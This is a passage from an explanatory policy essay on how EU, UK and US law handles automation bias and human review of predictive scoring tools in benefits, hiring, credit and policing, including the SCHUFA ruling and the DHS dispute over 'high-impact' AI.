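Many predictive tools that the AI Act does not ban fall into its "high-risk" category, which includes tools for criminal justice, public benefits and hiring. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the tool, to make effective human oversight possible, including by enabling the people who oversee the tool to "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the tool must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

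These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for tools in courts, policing, benefits and hiring, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the start for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley attributes the delay to the technical standards not being ready, which companies needed to show compliance.

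Tools already in use when the rules start will mostly be exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A benefits agency that adopts a tool in January 2027 and doesn't change its design could therefore use it for three and a half years before Article 14 applies.

The 2026 amendments also weakened a training duty already in force. Organisations must now take measures to support staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. Another change could help reveal biased review. Organisations that use AI, not just those that build it, may now process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A benefits office needs such data to check whether its caseworkers clear false flags more often for one ethnic group.

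Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe Article 14 is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias. They criticise it for not explaining how to prevent the bias or prove that it occurred. The explicit duty falls on the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions but not the caseload, staffing or managers' attitudes to overrides. Providers may decide that a paragraph in the manual is enough, though the experiments on warnings suggest it would achieve little.

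Automation bias is just as difficult to prove. One bad decision rarely shows it, because a careful official could have made the same mistake. Psychologists detect the bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, but Laux and Ruschemeier think recreating an office's work this way would usually cost too much for a lawsuit. They expect courts to rely on experts who examine the records, for example by checking time stamps for signs that reviewers were not paying attention.

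The experts also need to know what the right decision would have been. Suppose the maker of a hiring tool promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool then picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. Picking one more woman would have made the rates equal, so a recruiter could reasonably doubt that the result shows unfairness. If people cannot agree that the tool's list was unfair, they will struggle to show that the recruiter was wrong to accept it.

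Laux and Ruschemeier would interpret "effective" oversight as requiring measures that make automation bias less likely. They also want the technical standards to refer to current research, perhaps through a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. Testing each oversight arrangement would be better still, but they doubt legislators will require it for every high-risk system.

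They identify another gap in Article 6(3), which lets providers decide for themselves that a tool on the high-risk list poses no significant risk. A provider can decide this, for example, if the tool is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. But a reviewer might still defer to the tool, and no authority checks the provider's claim in advance, although the provider must register the tool. The gap is narrower than this for risk scores, because under Article 6(3) a listed tool that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

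### When a score becomes the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR is already in force, while the AI Act's oversight duties do not yet apply. It generally protects people from decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rest "solely" on automated processing. Here "solely" does refer to who decides. For years organisations could argue that the rule did not apply to them because a person signed off on each case, or because the company that produced the score did not act on it.

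SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made the second argument. It estimates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A woman identified in court as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her, and she asked the agency what data it held. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

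The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) sets out the concern of the German judges who referred the case. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to give the explanation that people are owed about automated decisions, and the bank could not give it because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

The National Law Review reports that in December 2023 the court ruled that producing a score can be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The ruling rested on the German court's finding, described by Verfassungsblog (2023), that banks refused applicants with low scores "in almost all cases".

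The ruling comes close to making over-reliance a legal test. If two agencies bought identical scores but their staff used them differently, Article 22 might cover the scores sent to one agency and not the other. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated even if the tool's provider and user have met every oversight duty in the AI Act and the official has real power to decide otherwise.

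A decision that meets this test can still be legal, since Article 22 allows automated decisions that a contract requires, that the person explicitly consents to, or that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The GDPR's preamble lists monitoring fraud and tax evasion among the purposes such a law might authorise. The Court of Justice left the German judges to decide whether German law contained a valid exception for credit scoring. A welfare agency authorised by a well-drafted statute could rely openly on its scores, though it would have to provide the safeguards.

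In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending Article 22. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the article would then no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early draft from the member states dropped this change. Governments agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, but White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* described talks with the European Parliament as still ahead. Article 22 therefore remained unamended at the start of December 2026.

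### What a claimant would need to show

The obvious evidence, how often a bad score leads to a bad outcome, is easy to misread. In an invented example, three benefits offices each receive 1,000 flags. For each flag, staff can either suspend the person's payments or clear it.

| Office | Wrong flags | Flags cleared | Share of flags followed | People wrongly suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good tool, staff examine every file and catch half of the mistakes | 40 | 20 | 98% | 20 |
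| B: poor tool, staff approve everything | 400 | 0 | 100% | 400 |
| C: poor tool, staff clear one flag in five at random | 400 | 200 | 80% | 320 |

A judge who looked only at the share of flags followed would treat the careful staff in office A much like the careless staff in office B, and might excuse office C. Office C's manager could have ordered the random clearances to lower that share. The "almost all cases" finding was enough in SCHUFA because nobody showed that banks reached the same answers independently, but a better-prepared defendant might try to show this.

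A claimant would therefore also want evidence of how staff work. If records show that caseworkers approved most flags within 20 seconds, they can hardly have read the files. Other useful evidence would include a rule that staff need a supervisor's permission to override the score, performance targets that penalize slow work, and proof that the reviewer saw only the score. The strongest evidence would come from having staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the score. Their decisions would change little in office A but might change a great deal in office B. Only the agency can run that test, and it has no reason to, because the results might prove the claimant's case.

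The agency also holds most of the other records. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, so someone may have to show that a decision was automated before they can get the information that would help them show it. A data protection authority is better placed, because the GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they handle personal data lawfully. People who suspect over-reliance may therefore do better to complain to the regulator than to sue alone, although the regulator in Hesse rejected OQ's complaint.

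Criminal courts and police come under a separate EU directive with a similar rule on automated decisions, and the SCHUFA ruling did not settle how much reliance on a score would trigger that rule. In a 2022 case on screening airline passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime, the Court of Justice required a person to check every match individually, by non-automated means and using objective criteria. These requirements give a claimant something more concrete to dispute than how strongly the official relied on the score, but they don't establish that the check catches errors.

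### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions, which took effect in February 2026, treat a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful.

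That definition makes it harder to pass off rubber-stamping as review, but the Act also loosened the restrictions on decisions made without a reviewer. Britain now generally permits significant automated decisions as long as the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. A British lender that admits to relying wholly on a score can often continue, but a lender that claims meaningful human involvement also avoids having to provide these safeguards. Organisations therefore still have an incentive to exaggerate the human's role, though a weaker one than under a prohibition.

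The Act made similar changes for the police. A force may withhold these safeguards in some circumstances, such as when telling a suspect about the decision would obstruct an investigation, but a person must meaningfully reconsider the decision soon afterwards. The quality of that review matters especially because it replaces the suspect's chance to object.

None of this bans predictive policing. Amnesty International UK called for a ban in its 2025 report *Automated Racism*, which found that almost three-quarters of UK police forces had used predictive tools, mostly to predict where crime would occur. The Green MP Siân Berry proposed a ban as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, but the House of Commons passed the bill without it in June 2025. Supporters of a ban do not want an exception for human review. Such an exception would defeat the ban's purpose, since officers already decide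 how to act on these predictions.

### American cities and states

In the United States, the clearest bans are local. Santa Cruz, California, one of the first cities to use PredPol, became the first to ban predictive policing in June 2020. Oakland followed in January 2021. These ordinances apply even though a human officer decides where to go and whom to stop. The Santa Cruz council can still approve a system if it finds that peer-reviewed research supports the technology and that it will protect civil rights and not perpetuate bias. A city ordinance does not bind the county sheriff or federal agents working in the city.

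Other American rules depend on how much people rely on the tool. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias each year. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer that decides its recruiters give the score slightly less weight than the interview can therefore avoid the audit.

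*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that student investigators checked 391 employers for compliance and found published audits from only 18. The investigators could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer with no published audit might have no such tool, or might have privately concluded that its tool was not covered. An exemption based on reliance can therefore hide non-compliance as well as encourage it.

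California's privacy regulator tried to define human involvement more precisely in its rules on automated decisions, which took effect in January 2026. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and businesses already using it have until January 2027 to comply. To be exempt, a business needs a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment came close to meeting all three conditions, but the biased model still misled them.

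By contrast, the state's rules on employment discrimination, in force since October 2025, cover software that merely assists a human decision, so having a recruiter make the final decision does not exempt an employer. In criminal courts, the *Loomis* ruling is still an example of the older reliance on judges' discretion.

### The Homeland Security dispute

A similar reliance test applies to federal agencies. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued Memorandum M-25-21, which requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI. AI counts as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. An agency using such AI must assess the effects on privacy and civil rights, train staff properly, and let affected people appeal, although its chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements.

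According to Froude's *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs the border and immigration agencies, has used this wording to keep several tools out of the category. The policy presumed that the tools were high-impact, but DHS said they were not because its staff did not fully rely on the outputs when making decisions. Froude, an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, calls this defence a fallacy, arguing that people cannot act independently of an output once they have seen it.

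Froude's main example is a surveillance tower that scans the border, judges whether a moving object is probably a person, and alerts agents. DHS says the system only reports what it detects. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

The tower is a weak example of over-reliance, because an agent who looks at the image can usually tell a person from a cow, which is far easier than judging a forecast. It is a better example of harm from selection, since the system has already selected whom agents will look at. Froude's broader claim also goes too far. Experiments show that people often can't set aside advice they have seen, but the Colorado social workers did not simply follow the risk scores they saw. If any influence made a tool high-impact, the category would include almost every piece of software an official consults.

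Her case against DHS doesn't need that claim. The policy covers a tool whose output is *a* principal basis for a decision, so there can be other important reasons too. Showing that staff did not rely fully on the output does not establish whether it was one of their main reasons. An immigration officer could base 60% of a judgement on a score and 40% on a file, and DHS's explanation would still be accurate. The policy has no equivalent of the SCHUFA finding about what usually follows a bad score, and the agency classifies its own tools.

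### Three ways to draw the line

Legislators can decide which tools to ban based on what they are used for, how heavily officials rely on them, or whether they have been shown to help. A ban on a use is the easiest to apply, because a judge does not have to work out what an official was thinking. Agencies get around it by redescribing what they do. They can predict crime on a street instead of by a person, pursue administrative irregularities instead of offences, or add a fact about the individual to a prediction based almost entirely on a profile. The European Commission anticipated this last tactic and insists that any added fact be real and substantial. Amnesty's proposal would prevent more of these workarounds by also covering predictions about places and tools that use hand-written rules, but a broader ban also removes more tools that might have made decisions fairer.

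A legal test based on how much staff rely on a tool addresses over-reliance most directly, but it makes the tool's legal status depend on working habits that vary between offices and with staffing. An agency can lower its measured reliance with random overrides, as office C did, or with a stock paragraph listing the "other factors" considered. It can also involve a person only after the important step. If software cuts 500 applicants to 50 and a recruiter then chooses carefully among the 50, a person has decided who gets the job, but nobody has reviewed the 450 who were rejected. After the SCHUFA ruling, one of those 450 could argue that the ranking was itself the decision.

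A reliance test can miss bias even when nobody tries to evade it. A judge who follows harsh recommendations for Black defendants but overrides them for white defendants relies on the tool less than a judge who follows all of them. The first judge is more likely to pass the test, but also to widen the racial gap.

Green proposes requiring agencies to prove that decisions are better with the tool. Santa Cruz's exception comes closest among the laws described here, although peer-reviewed research on a technology provides little evidence of how a particular police force will use it. An agency could satisfy Green's rule by testing the tool with its best staff and light caseloads, or by running a trial too small to detect harm and reporting that it found none. It could also change the tool after the trial. If a county wins approval for a tool that flags the riskiest 5% of families and later lowers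 the cut-off to flag 20%, its staff will have four times as many flags to review, and the trial evidence will no longer apply to their work.

Who has to produce the evidence may matter as much as where the law draws the line. Under most reliance tests, an agency that keeps poor records is harder to challenge than one that logs every override, which gives agencies a reason to keep poor records. Legislators could reverse this incentive by presuming that staff rely on a score unless the agency can show otherwise, using review times, override rates for each group, and a sample of cases decided without the score. Office A could meet that standard at some expense. Office C could produce an impressive override rate, but in its sample, caseworkers deciding without the score would clear many of the people whose payments the office had suspended.
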